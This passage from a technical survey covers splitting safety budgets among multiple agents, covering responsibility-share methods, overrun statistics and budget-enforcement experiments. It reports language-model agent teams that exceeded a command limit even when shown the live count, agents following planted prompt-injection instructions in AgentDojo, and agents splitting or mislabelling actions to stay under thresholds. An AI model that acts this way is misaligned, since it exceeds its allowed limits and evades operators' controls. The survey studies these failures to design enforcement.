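In theory, if the agents start within their limits, the reward never falls and every agent meets its limit on expected cost after every update. This guarantee requires exact costs and a check on how much each policy changes in every state. The practical version uses samples and linear approximations, so it can produce a policy that breaks a limit. When that happens, the agent takes a recovery step aimed only at reducing its cost. In tests on simulated robots whose body parts were separate agents, costs fell to about zero even when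 training began with unsafe policies.

### Dividing the penalty instead of the budget

Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, keep one limit for the whole team and divide the penalty. Their method is Lagrangian Responsibility Allocation, or LiRA. Let $c$ be the team's cost at one step, $\lambda$ the common multiplier and $N$ the number of agents. During training, agent $i$ maximises

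$$r_i-N\lambda\rho_i\,c,\qquad \rho_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho_i=1,$$

where $r_i$ is its ordinary reward and $\rho_i$ is its responsibility share. The multiplier rises and falls with the team's total cost, as in the previous section. If every agent has a share of $1/N$, each pays $\lambda$ per unit of cost, which is the ordinary common price. With several limits, each has its own multiplier and can have its own set of shares.

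In the running example, equal responsibility leads to eight near misses for A, two for B and 42.43 pallets delivered. Suppose the planner instead assigns two thirds of the responsibility to A and one third to B. The penalty per near miss is then $\tfrac43\lambda$ for A and $\tfrac23\lambda$ for B. The multiplier $\lambda$ settles at 2.01 instead of 2.12, and each robot causes five near misses. The total is still ten, but the robots deliver only 40.25 pallets.

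Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under their conditions, each set of shares leads to exactly one equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing its own policy within the limits. As the shares change, the equilibrium moves smoothly, and the multipliers adjust so that every active limit, meaning one that constrains the agents, is still met exactly. The total reward can change. The theorem assumes that each agent's reward is concave in its own choices, that costs are convex, that the agents' responses are stable enough to rule out a second equilibrium, and that the same limits stay active. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that neural-network policies violate these conditions.

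### When unequal responsibility helps

In the running example, unequal responsibility only made things worse. Under the theorem's conditions, equal responsibility is best if agents affect each other only through the cost and the operator values their rewards equally, because a common price then satisfies the equal-slope rule. One of Cao and colleagues' worked examples gives the same result. In that example, the best shares are unequal only if some agents' rewards count more than others'. If A's losses mattered three times as much as B's, A should bear a quarter of the responsibility and B three quarters.

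Unequal shares of the penalty can also help when one agent's behaviour changes another's reward. In a second worked example, two agents each want one unit of each of two resources, but have only one unit of each to share. Agent 1's use of the first resource hurts agent 2, and its use of the second helps agent 2. Agent 2's use of each resource has the opposite effect on agent 1. With equal shares, each agent uses half a unit of each resource, and their total reward is −0.5. If agent 1 bears three quarters of the penalty on the first resource and a quarter of the penalty on the second, it uses 0.25 units of the first and 0.75 units of the second. The total reward rises to −0.375, and the agents together still use exactly one unit of each resource.

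In the third case, one agent has to give way. Cao and colleagues describe two robots approaching a narrow corridor, one carrying an urgent package. Under equal penalties, both robots wait, although only the one without the package needs to.

Unequal shares can also make the two identical workers from the previous section behave differently. Each could earn 10 pallets by causing eight near misses. With responsibility shares of 0.6 and 0.4, the penalty per near miss is $1.2\lambda$ for the first worker and $0.8\lambda$ for the second. At any multiplier between 1.04 and 1.56, only the second worker works, and the total is eight near misses. The planner has to stop adjusting the multiplier once it finds such a value. If it keeps lowering the multiplier because the total is below ten, both workers will eventually work again.

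### Learning the shares by looking ahead

To choose the shares, LiRA tests how the agents would respond to them over the next few training updates:

1. Save a checkpoint of everything needed to resume training, including the policies and the multipliers.
2. Start several copies from the checkpoint and train each for a few updates with the current shares.
3. Measure each copy's total reward on fresh runs, and estimate how a small change in the shares would have affected it.
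4. Discard the copies, adjust the shares and train the real agents from the checkpoint for a while.

For the estimate in step 3, let $\phi$ be the numbers that determine the shares, $q$ the number of updates in each copy, $W$ the total reward afterwards and $V_q$ its expected value. Then

$$\nabla_\phi V_q=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{dW}{d\phi}\Big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[W\sum_{t=0}^{q-1}s_t\Big],$$

where $s_t$ measures how a change in $\phi$ would alter the log-probability of collecting the $t$-th batch of training data. The first term covers the effect of the shares on what the agents learn from given data. The second is needed because agents that have learned something different also collect different data. This second effect begins with the second batch, so a look-ahead needs at least two updates to include it.

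The objective counts reward but not cost, so the method relies on the multiplier to keep the total within the limit. In one test, however, Cao and colleagues hold the multiplier fixed during the look-ahead, which could mislead the planner in the running example. Suppose the planner lowers A's responsibility from 0.5 to 0.4 and leaves the multiplier at 2.12 while the robots fully adapt. They would deliver 49.5 pallets instead of 42.4, but only because the total had risen to 13.9 near misses. Once the multiplier had risen enough to bring the total back to ten, they would deliver 42.0, slightly fewer than the original 42.4. A look-ahead of two updates wouldn't let the robots adapt this far, so the error would probably be smaller.

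### Four tests of learned responsibility

Cao and colleagues compared LiRA to splitting responsibility equally among the agents and to giving each agent its own multiplier. The table gives means and standard deviations over six training runs for driving and three for each of the other tasks. Total rewards are comparable only within a task.

| Task and measure | Limit | Equal shares | Separate multipliers | LiRA |
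|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling, 3 buildings: reward (thousands) | | −16.87 ± 3.04 | −16.87 ± 3.04 | −14.51 ± 1.66 |
| Electricity above the cap (kWh) | 28.76 | 28.44 ± 5.97 | 28.44 ± 5.97 | 28.73 ± 7.48 |
| Inventory, 400 products: reward (millions) | | −596.31 ± 5.00 | −597.27 ± 3.76 | −591.36 ± 4.48 |
| Rejected orders, first link (millions) | 20.35 | 21.51 ± 0.25 | 21.56 ± 0.23 | 21.30 ± 0.18 |
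| Rejected orders, second link (thousands) | 32.69 | 27.71 ± 2.31 | 27.54 ± 2.21 | 28.68 ± 0.90 |
| Harvesting, 7 agents: reward | | 42.73 ± 12.22 | 44.73 ± 3.79 | 50.27 ± 2.53 |
| Shared cost | 68.00 | 33.24 ± 10.08 | 33.38 ± 5.18 | 36.82 ± 2.40 |
| Driving, 4 cars: reward | | 49.72 ± 22.20 | 60.94 ± 13.45 | 64.26 ± 19.98 |
| Safety events per 1,000 steps | 1.00 | 1.017 ± 0.343 | 1.337 ± 1.466 | 0.890 ± 0.407 |

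LiRA has the highest average reward in every task, but the evidence that it respects the limits is weaker. In the inventory task, every method exceeds the first limit, LiRA by 4.7% and equal shares by 5.7%. LiRA's reward in that task is less than 1% higher.

In the harvesting task, all three methods use only about half of the limit, and LiRA earns more while using slightly more of it. The theorem doesn't explain this gain, because it concerns limits that are exactly met. With so much of the limit unused, the multiplier should fall towards zero, and then it hardly matters how the agents divide the penalty.

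Driving is the only one of the four that limits safety events. The headline improvement of up to 29% also comes from driving, but that is over equal shares. The improvement over separate multipliers is about 5%. Rewards vary so much between training runs that six runs can't establish either figure firmly. LiRA's average of 0.890 events is below the limit, but at least one run must have exceeded it. The reported standard deviation is 0.407, and it could have been at most 0.27 if all six runs had been below the limit.

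The same reasoning applies to the cooling task, where three buildings share a cap on electricity and the cost is the total amount above it. LiRA's average cost of 28.73 kWh is just under the limit of 28.76. But at least one of its three training runs exceeded the limit, because their standard deviation was 7.48 and could have been at most about 0.05 if all three had met it. Cao and colleagues report one run in detail, with a cost of 23.78 kWh. If the average uses that same figure, the other two runs must have cost about 25.1 and 37.3 kWh, which puts one of them 30% over the limit. At least one run with equal shares also exceeded the limit.

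The detailed run shows how the reward improved. The first two buildings cooled their rooms too much, and the third tended to be too warm. LiRA gave the three buildings responsibility shares of 0.395, 0.387 and 0.218. They used 37.6, 32.7 and 18.9 kWh less electricity than under equal shares. The first building's comfort score rose by 4,430 points, the second's rose by 480, and the third's fell by 30.

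The result is sensible, but a building that cools too much wastes electricity and makes its own rooms less comfortable, so a well-trained policy should stop doing this whatever its share. The buildings also seem to affect each other only through the cap, so the theory gives no reason for unequal responsibility here. A more likely explanation is that the larger penalty corrected a mistake sooner than ordinary training would have. The buildings had only 300 real training updates, each on 12 steps of data.

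The result also depends on the settings. Cao and colleagues tried six alternatives, changing how far ahead the method looks, the number of copies or how fast the shares change. All six exceeded the limit on average, and three earned less than equal shares did. The chosen setting did best on the same three training runs that appear in the main results, so some of its advantage may be luck. It also requires a lot of extra computation, because for every ten updates that the real agents keep, the copies make 16 that the method discards.

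LiRA gives an agent the same share in every situation, which doesn't suit the three carriers because which robot should steer away depends on where the wall is. *Learning Safety Burden Allocation by Equilibrium Response* (Cao, 2026) uses a neural network to set the shares from the current state, so that an agent takes a larger share when it can easily reduce the cost.

### Charging agents for their influence

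SafeDiSTL divides the cost by how strongly each agent's actions influenced it, rather than by their effect on reward. The cost of a run is its worst violation of a requirement that must hold at every moment, such as "keep the load at least two centimetres from every obstacle". If the load is too close by 0, 2, 1, 5 and 3 millimetres at five successive steps, the cost is 5. The method assigns 2 to the second step and 3 to the fourth, because the worst violation so far increases by those amounts, and nothing to the other steps.

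To divide each increase, it computes the derivative of the run's safety margin with respect to every action of every agent. Let $z_{i,t}$ be the size of this derivative for agent $i$ at step $t$, and let $\Delta c_t$ be the increase in the cost at that step. The agent's charge is

$$N\,\Delta c_t\,\frac{z_{i,t}}{z_{1,t}+\dots+z_{N,t}}.$$

If the increase is 3 and the three robots account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the influence, their charges are 5.4, 2.7 and 0.9, which still average 3. The common multiplier depends on the undivided cost, so changing the division affects what each robot learns but not how the method compares the team's cost with its limit. Each robot also learns to predict its future charges, which lets it connect a collision with a turn it made several steps earlier.

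The size of the derivative doesn't show whether an agent is helping or causing harm. A robot that pushes hard to keep the load off the wall can have more influence than the two that let it drift, in which case it receives the largest charge. Zheng and colleagues list this as a limitation.

The worst violation doesn't limit a total, just as the largest loss in a chain of agents, discussed earlier, doesn't. Once the load has come 5 millimetres too close, any number of later 4-millimetre violations will leave the worst violation unchanged.

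### Three tests of influence

In the first test, three robots push a package around one, two or three obstacles. In the second, four agents must pass through two gaps without losing radio contact with each other. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the team reached its goal and met the shared requirement throughout, averaged over six training runs. MAPPO is a standard method that ignores the requirement. MAPPO-Lagrangian, also from Gu and colleagues, adds multipliers to MAPPO. The equal-charge column gives the best of four versions that charge every agent the same.

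| Task | MAPPO | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | Equal charges | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package, 1 obstacle | 8.8 ± 4.4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 7.0 ± 3.7 | 5.6 ± 7.7 | 35.6 ± 9.6 |
| Package, 2 obstacles | 2.5 ± 1.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 4.5 ± 0.9 | 4.1 ± 4.0 | 16.2 ± 11.0 |
| Package, 3 obstacles | 1.0 ± 0.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 2.2 ± 1.0 | 0.6 ± 0.7 | 3.5 ± 2.3 |
| Staying in contact | 0.8 ± 1.0 | 4.4 ± 2.0 | 32.8 ± 8.6 | 12.0 ± 9.1 | 43.9 ± 4.4 |

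The comparison with equal charges is the most informative because SafeDiSTL and the equal-charge versions all train one network for all the agents. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian train a separate network for each agent, which may put them at a disadvantage. With one obstacle, charging agents by influence instead of equally raises the success rate from 5.6% to 35.6%. This is strong evidence that how the cost is divided matters when robots move one object together.

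Most of that gain comes from reaching the goal more often. With one obstacle, SafeDiSTL kept the package clear in 82% of runs, compared with 75% for the best equal-charge version. With three obstacles, it kept the package clear in only 17% of runs, compared with 71% for the equal-charge version, but that version almost never delivered the package. These figures are far too low for use in a warehouse.

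The third test is a simulated road network in which six regions control how many vehicles enter a shared centre, which should hold at most about 8,786. Zheng and colleagues report results relative to MAPPO, which completed the most trips of the four main methods but usually overfilled the centre. SafeDiSTL completed 71.4% as many trips as MAPPO, MACPO 47.6% and MAPPO-Lagrangian 42.5%. All three spent less than 1% as much time above the limit as MAPPO.

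However, one version with equal charges completed 78.6% as many trips as MAPPO, also with very little time above the limit, so the advantage over the two older methods doesn't come from charging by influence. The division may matter less here because the vehicles each region admits simply add up, whereas a package's movement depends on how the forces combine.

The method also needs differentiable dynamics, meaning a simulator that can compute how a small change in any action would alter the rest of the run. This is hard to compute when objects collide or people react. Zheng and colleagues suggest changing each action slightly and rerunning the simulation. In the package task, three robots choose two force values at each of 500 steps, so a single run would need 3,000 extra simulations.

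### Counting only avoidable risk

Comparing an agent's action with a safer choice can show whether the agent helped or caused harm. In *CARGO*, Teng, Li and Huang (2026) train cars to merge onto a motorway and hold each car responsible only for risk it could have avoided. A model predicts what would follow from the car's actual action and from a more cautious version of its policy. The car's responsibility is the amount by which its actual action is riskier. By this measure, a robot that had pushed a load away from a wall would bear no responsibility. If an action endangers one car and protects another, the benefit doesn't cancel the harm.

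Teng and colleagues also point out that a fair division of responsibility may demand changes that the agents can't all make at once. They therefore limit each car's required improvement to what one training update could achieve, then check the cars' changes together. In heavy traffic, their method's success rate was 66% higher and its crash rate 56% lower than the best competing method's on each measure. Each car has its own cost limit, so these results don't show how well the method would enforce a limit on the cars' total cost.

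*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) studies several well-known formulas for dividing blame among agents. One is the Shapley value, which averages an agent's effect over every order in which the group could form. The paper shows that the Shapley value doesn't always give agents an incentive to perform better, and that another formula, the Banzhaf index, can assign them too much blame.

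### Responsibility in training and limits in operation

A responsibility share of 0.4 sets how strongly a robot learns to avoid the common cost. It doesn't allow the robot to cause four of ten near misses. After training, only the learned behaviour remains. Teng and colleagues, for example, remove their risk and attribution models before the cars drive. If a shift has already had ten near misses, robots trained in any of these ways carry on as before unless something else stops them.

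Responsibility can also apply during operation. *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (2024) describes a safety filter that changes the agents' intended movements just enough to avoid a collision. The responsibility allocation determines how much each agent must deviate, and at one extreme a single agent makes the whole change. This settles who gives way at a given moment, but it doesn't limit the total cost of a run.

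When the limit is on the total, the planner can treat the three carriers as one subordinate, give them a single share for the job, and subtract each collision from it once. It then doesn't have to divide a joint collision among them. If they use up the share, all three have to put the load down, regardless of which of them steered badly.

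## How can subordinates each keep to their share and together exceed the limit?

When the shares add up to the limit, the total stays within it if every subordinate keeps to its share on every run and the harm is recorded accurately. The total can exceed the limit if either condition fails. Subordinates may keep to their shares only on average, so how often the total exceeds the limit depends on how often their bad runs coincide. Or the records may leave out some of the harm, because two actions are harmful only in combination or because someone set the amount recorded for an action too low.

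### Shares that hold only on average

Suppose twenty workers each take one risky action per run. Each action causes a cost of 1 with probability 0.5, independently of the others, and the limit on the total is 10. Each worker has a share of 0.5 and meets it exactly on average, so the average total is 10. But the total exceeds 10 in 41% of runs, equals 10 in about 18%, and is below 10 in the other 41%.

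These overruns are usually small. When the total exceeds 10, the average excess is 2.1 units, and the total reaches 15 or more in only 2% of runs.

Adding workers makes the overruns smaller relative to the limit, but not rarer. With 2,000 workers and a limit of 1,000, the total exceeds the limit in 49% of runs, but by more than 5% in only about 1%. De Nijs observed the same pattern in simulated advertising, where a plan for 1,000 customers met its budget on average but exceeded it about half the time.

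### One event that reaches every worker

Now suppose each of twenty workers uses one unit of the budget with probability 0.25, so the average total is 5, half the limit. If the workers are independent, the total exceeds 10 in 0.4% of runs. But suppose they all respond to one event, such as an alarm that sends every robot through the same crowded aisle, and the alarm sounds in a quarter of runs. The total is then 20 in those runs and 0 in the rest, so it exceeds the limit by 10 units in 25% of runs.

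Auditing the workers one at a time can't detect this, because each worker has a cost of 1 on a quarter of runs in both cases. The planner has to compare the workers' costs from the same run. One simple test is to compare the variance of the total cost (its average squared distance from the mean) with the sum of the workers' own variances, which is 3.75 here. The two are equal when the workers are independent, but with the common alarm the variance of the total is 75.

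A shared trigger can cause most of the harm even if it is infrequent and only partly determines what the workers do. Suppose an alarm sounds on one run in ten and raises each worker's probability of causing a cost from about 0.19 to 0.8. Each worker's average probability is still about 0.25, but the total exceeds the limit in about 10% of runs, roughly 25 times as often as with independent workers.

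### Planning for a lower limit

The usual remedy for both problems is to plan for an average total well below the true limit. The reserve formula from de Nijs's thesis, introduced with fixed splits, gives the size of the gap. For twenty workers that can each cause at most one unit, and an accepted overrun rate of 5%, the reserve is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln(1/0.05)\times 20}\approx 5.5.$$

The average total therefore has to stay below 4.5, and each worker's share falls from 0.5 to 0.23. The formula in the earlier conference paper by de Nijs and colleagues omits the square on each agent's maximum use. This makes no difference when the maximum is one unit, but for the earlier example of two robots it gives a reserve of 5.5 instead of 17.3.

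If the twenty workers really are independent, a limit of 4.5 is stricter than necessary. The total would exceed 10 in only about 0.2% of runs, although the operator accepts 5%. De Nijs and colleagues therefore relax the limit by simulation:

1. Start with the limit from the formula and compute a policy for each agent.
2. Simulate many runs and record the totals.
3. Use these totals to estimate how high the planning limit could be before overruns reached the accepted rate.
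4. Raise the limit part of the way towards this estimate and repeat until the simulated overrun rate matches the accepted one.

In the example, the limit would settle at about 6.9. In the advertising simulation, this procedure greatly reduced overspending with very little loss of value. When there were enough agents, simulated rovers did almost as well with the tightened limit as without it, and had about a hundredth as many overruns. The procedure is less practical for rare events, because at an accepted rate of 0.1% it takes about 10,000 simulated runs to produce ten overruns. De Nijs warns that the number of runs becomes prohibitive at very low rates.

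The more serious problem is that the formula assumes independence. The table shows how low the planned average must be to keep overruns to 5% under different assumptions.

| What the planner knows about the workers | Highest average total |
|---|---|
| They are independent, and their exact probabilities are known | 6.9 |
| They are independent, and each causes at most one unit | 4.5 |
| They all respond to one event | 1.0 |
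| Nothing about how their costs are related | 0.55 |

The last figure comes from Markov's inequality, because an overrun here means a total of at least 11. If the planner uses 4.5 and the workers all respond to one event, they exceed the limit in 23% of runs instead of the accepted 5%.

De Nijs justifies treating agents as independent by assuming that they carry out their policies without communicating and that an overrun doesn't affect them. This is correct in his models, where each agent's state changes separately. Assuming independence is risky in a warehouse, because two robots that never communicate can still react to the same alarm.

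Another part of the thesis suggests a better approach for triggers that everyone can observe. There, the available power depends on the weather, and all agents see the same weather. The plan sets a separate limit for each weather condition, so low use in one condition can't offset high use in another. In the partial alarm example above, a separate limit for alarm runs would show that the total averages 16 on those runs, although the overall average is only 5. In simulated rescue and heating problems, planning for each condition separately gave better results and fewer overruns than planning for an average condition. If the agents are independent once the condition is known, the planner can also tighten each limit separately. But the method covers only triggers the designer has thought of.

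### Actions that are harmful only together

Enforcing strict shares on every run prevents overruns from averages and common triggers, but it doesn't help when the costs are incomplete. Suppose a storeroom has two exits, and robots A and B each block a different one with a pallet. Either pallet alone would be harmless because people could use the other exit, but together they trap everyone inside.

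The total cost has a term that belongs to neither robot:

$$c(a_A,a_B)=c_A(a_A)+c_B(a_B)+c_{AB}(a_A,a_B).$$

Here the first two terms are zero and the third is large. A planner that adds up the robots' separate costs gets zero, and each robot stays within its share, however small.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no list of approved agents can solve this problem in general. In the storeroom, for example, suppose a list contained exactly the behaviours that are safe in combination. If both robots use the north door, the south door stays free, so the list must include "A at north" and "B at north". For the same reason, it must include "A at south" and "B at south". But then the list includes both "A at north" and "B at south", which together block both exits.

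The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of workers. Twenty workers form 190 pairs. If each pair has a 1% chance of causing an extra cost of 1, the pairs add 1.9 to the average total. Forty workers form 780 pairs, which add 7.8.

The same thing happens with software agents. One agent might copy details from an address book into a calendar entry, and another might later email the calendar to someone outside the company. Both steps can look routine. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) proposes checking each action immediately before it takes effect, together with the relevant history of the whole session. In the storeroom, this would let the planner count blocking the south exit against B's share because A has already blocked the north one.

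Catching a harmful combination of actions requires one program to track what all the agents have done. *Pandora's Toolbox* notes that agents may belong to different parties, each with its own safety checks, so there may be no single monitor that covers them all. A monitor that did would also need a rule for recognising harmful combinations.

### Charges below the true cost

A recorded total can be within the limit while the true total is above it, as with the robot whose sensors missed half of its near misses. If the records include only 80% of the harm, a recorded total of 10 means a true total of 12.5. To find the error, the planner has to compare the records with an independent source, such as injury reports or camera footage.

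A charge can also be too low because it summarises an uncertain loss badly. Suppose the planner charges each action its 95th-percentile loss, the amount that the loss stays within 95% of the time. A shortcut has a 4% chance of causing an injury, which counts as a loss of 100, and otherwise causes no loss. Its 95th-percentile loss is zero, so the planner charges nothing for it. If the robots take fifty such shortcuts with independent risks, the total charge is still zero, but the average total loss is 200 and the chance of at least one injury is 87%.

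Counting the average of the worst 5% of outcomes against the budget would avoid this. That average is 80 for each shortcut, since injuries make up four fifths of the worst 5%. Fifty shortcuts would then use 4,000 units of budget, although their average total harm is 200. The 4,000 figure is accurate only if all fifty injuries happen together, so this method ensures that rare harms count against the budget but can block much safe work.

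Agents can also exceed the limit together by describing an action as a type that counts less against the safety budget, or by dividing it into pieces that each fall below a threshold. The program that decides how much each action counts therefore shouldn't rely on the agents' descriptions, and should add up related pieces.

### A simulated purchasing fleet

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulated several of these failures in a fleet of purchasing agents. The loss is money that the company can't recover, rather than physical harm. Fifty agents each buy supplies for one product line. Each agent may spend up to $50,000 per order and has a limit on how often it can order. The company tolerates up to $250,000 in total unrecoverable losses.

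A run has 1,000 time steps. Purchases have a median value of about $15,000, and the company recovers three quarters of a purchase's value on average. In calm periods, each agent proposes a purchase with probability 0.0005 per step. A warning of rising prices then reaches all the agents, and the probability rises to 0.05 for 50 steps. Together, the agents make about 24 proposals in the calm steps and 125 in the 50 steps after the warning.

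Every purchase passed the local checks, but the fleet exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs. The table gives the average loss for different fleet sizes.

| Number of agents | Loss with local checks only |
|---|---|
| 10 | Within the limit |
| 50 | 2.4 times the limit |
| 200 | 9.7 times the limit |
| 1,000 | 48 times the limit |

The figure is as high as 48 because the design holds the limit at $250,000 while the fleet grows, and twenty times as many agents lose about twenty times as much. A company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably tolerate a larger loss.

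The local checks also never divided the company's limit. Fifty orders of $50,000 come to $2.5 million, of which about $625,000 would be unrecoverable on average. A fixed split would give each agent $5,000. This could protect the total, but at the charges Mohammadi and Bindschaedler use, that share wouldn't cover a purchase above about $9,600, well below the median. They list fixed shares among the alternatives they ran but don't report how well these did, though that is the most natural comparison.

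Their solution is one account for the whole fleet. Before each purchase, trusted software charges the account 52% of the price, which is the 95th percentile of the unrecoverable loss. If the charge would take the account above $250,000, the software refuses the purchase. With this account, the fleet stayed within the limit in all 300 runs, so the true overrun rate in this simulation is probably below 1.3%.

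The account made the fleet cautious. A purchase uses budget equal to 52% of its value but loses only 25% of its value on average, so the average loss was only 48% of the limit. During the burst, the software allowed 14% of the proposed purchases. Once the budget ran out, even routine purchases had to wait for the next period.

Simpler controls had larger drawbacks. A circuit breaker, which stops all purchases once the observed loss reaches the limit, let the loss exceed the limit by 3% when information was immediate. When the information arrived 50 steps late, the loss reached 2.2 times the limit. In a test with both refundable and final purchases, charging by the type of purchase let the agents complete 1.8 times as much business by value as charging every purchase its full price.

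### Where the common account fails

The account's protection depends on the size of the charges. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler halved them, the fleet exceeded its limit in 32% of runs. The halved charge of 26% barely covers the average loss of 25%, so a full account corresponds to an average loss of about 96% of the limit, and ordinary variation can push the loss over the limit. Doubling the budget while keeping the original charges has the same effect and led to overruns in 33% of runs.

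A more worrying test lowered the average recovery during the burst from 75% to 25%, as could happen if many buyers tried to cancel orders with the same supplier at once. Each burst purchase then lost 75% of its value on average but still counted for only 52% of it in the account. The fleet exceeded its limit in 59% of runs, while the account showed it within the limit. When the account is full, the fleet is over its limit on average if burst purchases make up more than about 54% of the account.

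Raising the charges during the burst helped only if the software detected the change almost immediately. With a five-step delay, the fleet still exceeded its limit in 39% of runs, and a ten-step delay was no better than no detection. The fleet proposes about 2.5 purchases per step during the burst and the account has room for about 17, so the fleet can use up the budget in about seven steps, before the higher charges take effect.

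A common trigger can make many agents act at once. A common account can stop them because it counts every action before allowing it. If the trigger also makes each action more harmful, the account still counts the actions correctly but deducts too little from the safety budget for each one. In the warehouse, a power cut might send every robot towards the charging bay and also switch off the lights. The account could limit how many robots move, but its usual deduction for a blind corner would be too low in the dark.

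### Evidence from recorded agent behaviour

The simulation assumes that agents react to common triggers. To test this, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. τ-bench tests agents that use tools to serve customers, and AgentDojo tests resistance to prompt injection. About 22% of the agents' tool calls had an external effect, such as a payment, a deletion or a sent message.

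The τ-bench analysis treated repeated attempts at the same task as a fleet, using 165 tasks with at least three attempts each. Agents agreed on which external action to take far more often than expected by chance. But they all received the same request, and a competent agent should usually do what the customer asked, so this agreement is weak evidence about agents with different jobs.

AgentDojo is a better test because agents with different tasks encountered the same planted instruction. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 35 instructions with at least 20 runs each. On average, 84% of the agents that encountered a given instruction took the same external action, and the lowest share for any instruction was 48%. So one malicious message can plausibly make many agents with different tasks take the same action.

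They conclude that common triggers are "the common case", which goes further than the data. The benchmarks deliberately give agents the same request or the same attack, so they can't show how often agents share a trigger in ordinary work. The records show which actions agents took, not how much loss remained afterwards. This evidence supports the assumption that agents act together, but it doesn't test the drop in recovery that made the common account fail.

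The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. They based the charges on the simulation's own loss distribution, so the safety results are optimistic. A real operator would have to estimate that distribution and might have little data on serious losses. The simulated account also never gives budget back after a refund, so the simulation probably overstates how much work the account blocks.

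### Policies that see what is left

A shared account can block an action, but an agent that can't see how much of the budget remains may plan badly. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020) gives two small examples in which a run ends as soon as its cost exceeds a budget of 0.5.

In one example, a safe action always has a cost of 0.5 and leads to a reward of 0.5. A risky action has a cost of either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and leads to a reward of 0.8 if the run continues. Both have an average cost of 0.5, so an algorithm that limits only the average cost chooses the risky action for its larger reward. But half the time, this action breaks the per-run limit and ends the run before the reward, so the algorithm earns only 0.4 on average, less than it would with the safe action.

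The other example shows why the agent needs to see its remaining budget. As printed, the first step uses either 0 or 1 units of budget, but using 1 would end the run, so suppose it uses 0 or 0.5 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between an action that uses no budget and has a reward of 0.5, and one that uses 0.5 units and has a reward of 1. It should take the second only if it has 0.5 units left. If the agent can see its remaining budget, it earns 0.75 on average without exceeding the limit. Otherwise, it has to take the action that uses no budget every time to be safe, and it earns 0.5.

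With a common budget, an agent's best choice also depends on how much the others have used. Suppose the twenty workers from the first example act in turn, and each sees the total used so far and takes its risky action only if at least one unit remains. The table compares this with the other arrangements, assuming the workers are independent and each risky action uses some of the budget half the time.

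| Arrangement | Workers that act, on average | Runs above 10 |
|---|---|---|
| An average share of 0.5 for each worker | 20 | 41% |
| An average total of 4.5, from the reserve formula | 9.1 | 0.2% |
| A strict share of 1 for ten workers and 0 for the rest | 10 | None |
| A common count that every worker can see | 18.2 | None |

The common count allows almost as much work as the average shares, and the total never exceeds 10, even if the workers are not independent. If all their risky actions cause harm on the same run, the first ten workers use up the budget and the other ten stay idle.

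When agents can communicate only occasionally, the planner can recalculate their plans during the run. In *Risk-Aware Conditional Replanning for Globally Constrained Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, De Nijs and Stuckey (2020) replan only when the risk of exceeding a limit becomes too high. They report that this takes less computing and achieves more than simple replanning, while keeping to the limits.

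The result in the last row of the table depends on the workers acting in turn with an up-to-date count. If one unit remains and two workers see it at the same moment, both may act, and the total can reach 11.

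## Who should hold the count while subordinates spend?

Subordinates that act on the same reading of a common count can exceed the limit by more than one unit. Suppose the budget has ten near misses left, and robots A and B each plan a shortcut that could cause up to six. A checks the count and finds room for six, and B does the same before A has caused any. If each shortcut then causes six, the total is twelve, two more than the budget allowed, even though the count was correct at both checks.

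Heng (2026) states as a proposition in *Global Coherence* that if agents share a budget and each checks only its own spending, two of them can each make a valid spend from the same starting point and together exceed the budget. The case where nothing has been spent yet proves this, because each agent may then use the whole budget $B$, and two agents that do so use $2B$. Checking more often doesn't help, because no check can include spending that another agent has started but not yet recorded.

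Heng gives two main remedies. The first is to keep a single authoritative count and check the total before any action takes effect. The second is to set quotas that add up to the limit, which is the fixed split described earlier and also leaves some of the budget idle. A single count wastes less, but some component has to hold it, and every action has to go through that component.

### Showing the count and enforcing it

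Heng tested both remedies on TeamBench, a benchmark in which three language-model agents (a planner, an executor and a verifier) work on a task together. In one task, the team may run at most 20 commands in total. Every team used gpt-6-sol, and Heng ran each arrangement five times.

| Arrangement | Runs over the limit | Fully successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Agents see the live count | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
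| The surrounding program refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Quotas of 14 for the executor and 6 for the verifier | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The ordinary teams ran between 57 and 72 commands. Showing agents the live count lowered the median from 70 to 29, still well over the limit of 20. When the program that runs the commands also held the count, every run stopped at exactly 20, and the program refused between 1 and 32 further attempts. The average score for partial progress was no lower, at 0.874 compared with 0.860 for the ordinary teams.

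Simultaneous checks probably explain little of this overspending. If each agent issues one command at a time, three agents acting at once can exceed a limit of 20 by at most two, but the median team with a live count exceeded it by nine. Most of the excess must have come from agents that kept acting after the count had passed 20. The experiment is therefore evidence that something has to enforce the count, not evidence of how often agents check at the same moment. It also suggests that a learned controller shouldn't keep the count, since these teams overspent despite having a planner and a verifier. It is better to keep the count in the ordinary software that carries out the actions.

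Five runs of one task with one model is a small sample. This matters little for the program that refuses commands, because that program makes a 21st command impossible. It matters more for the live count, where four overruns in five runs are consistent with a true overrun rate between about 28% and 99%. The budget also counts command runs rather than harm, and how much of the budget each run uses is known in advance, unlike harm.

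The quotas produced more successful runs than the common count, but the comparison is confounded because the teams with the common count also had to pass an extra check on the verifier's approval. Quotas may still have an advantage, because with a common count the executor can use all 20 commands and leave the verifier none to check the work with. Heng also tried refusing commands once fewer than five would remain, which prevented overruns too but left part of the budget unused.

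In an earlier round of the study, the guard made no difference in 27 runs because it counted entries in a record that the task already limited. Meanwhile, the teams ran 22 to 67 shell commands against a limit of 20. Similarly, in a warehouse, a guard that counts emergency stops could work perfectly while the robots exceed their limit on near misses.

### Checks that come too late

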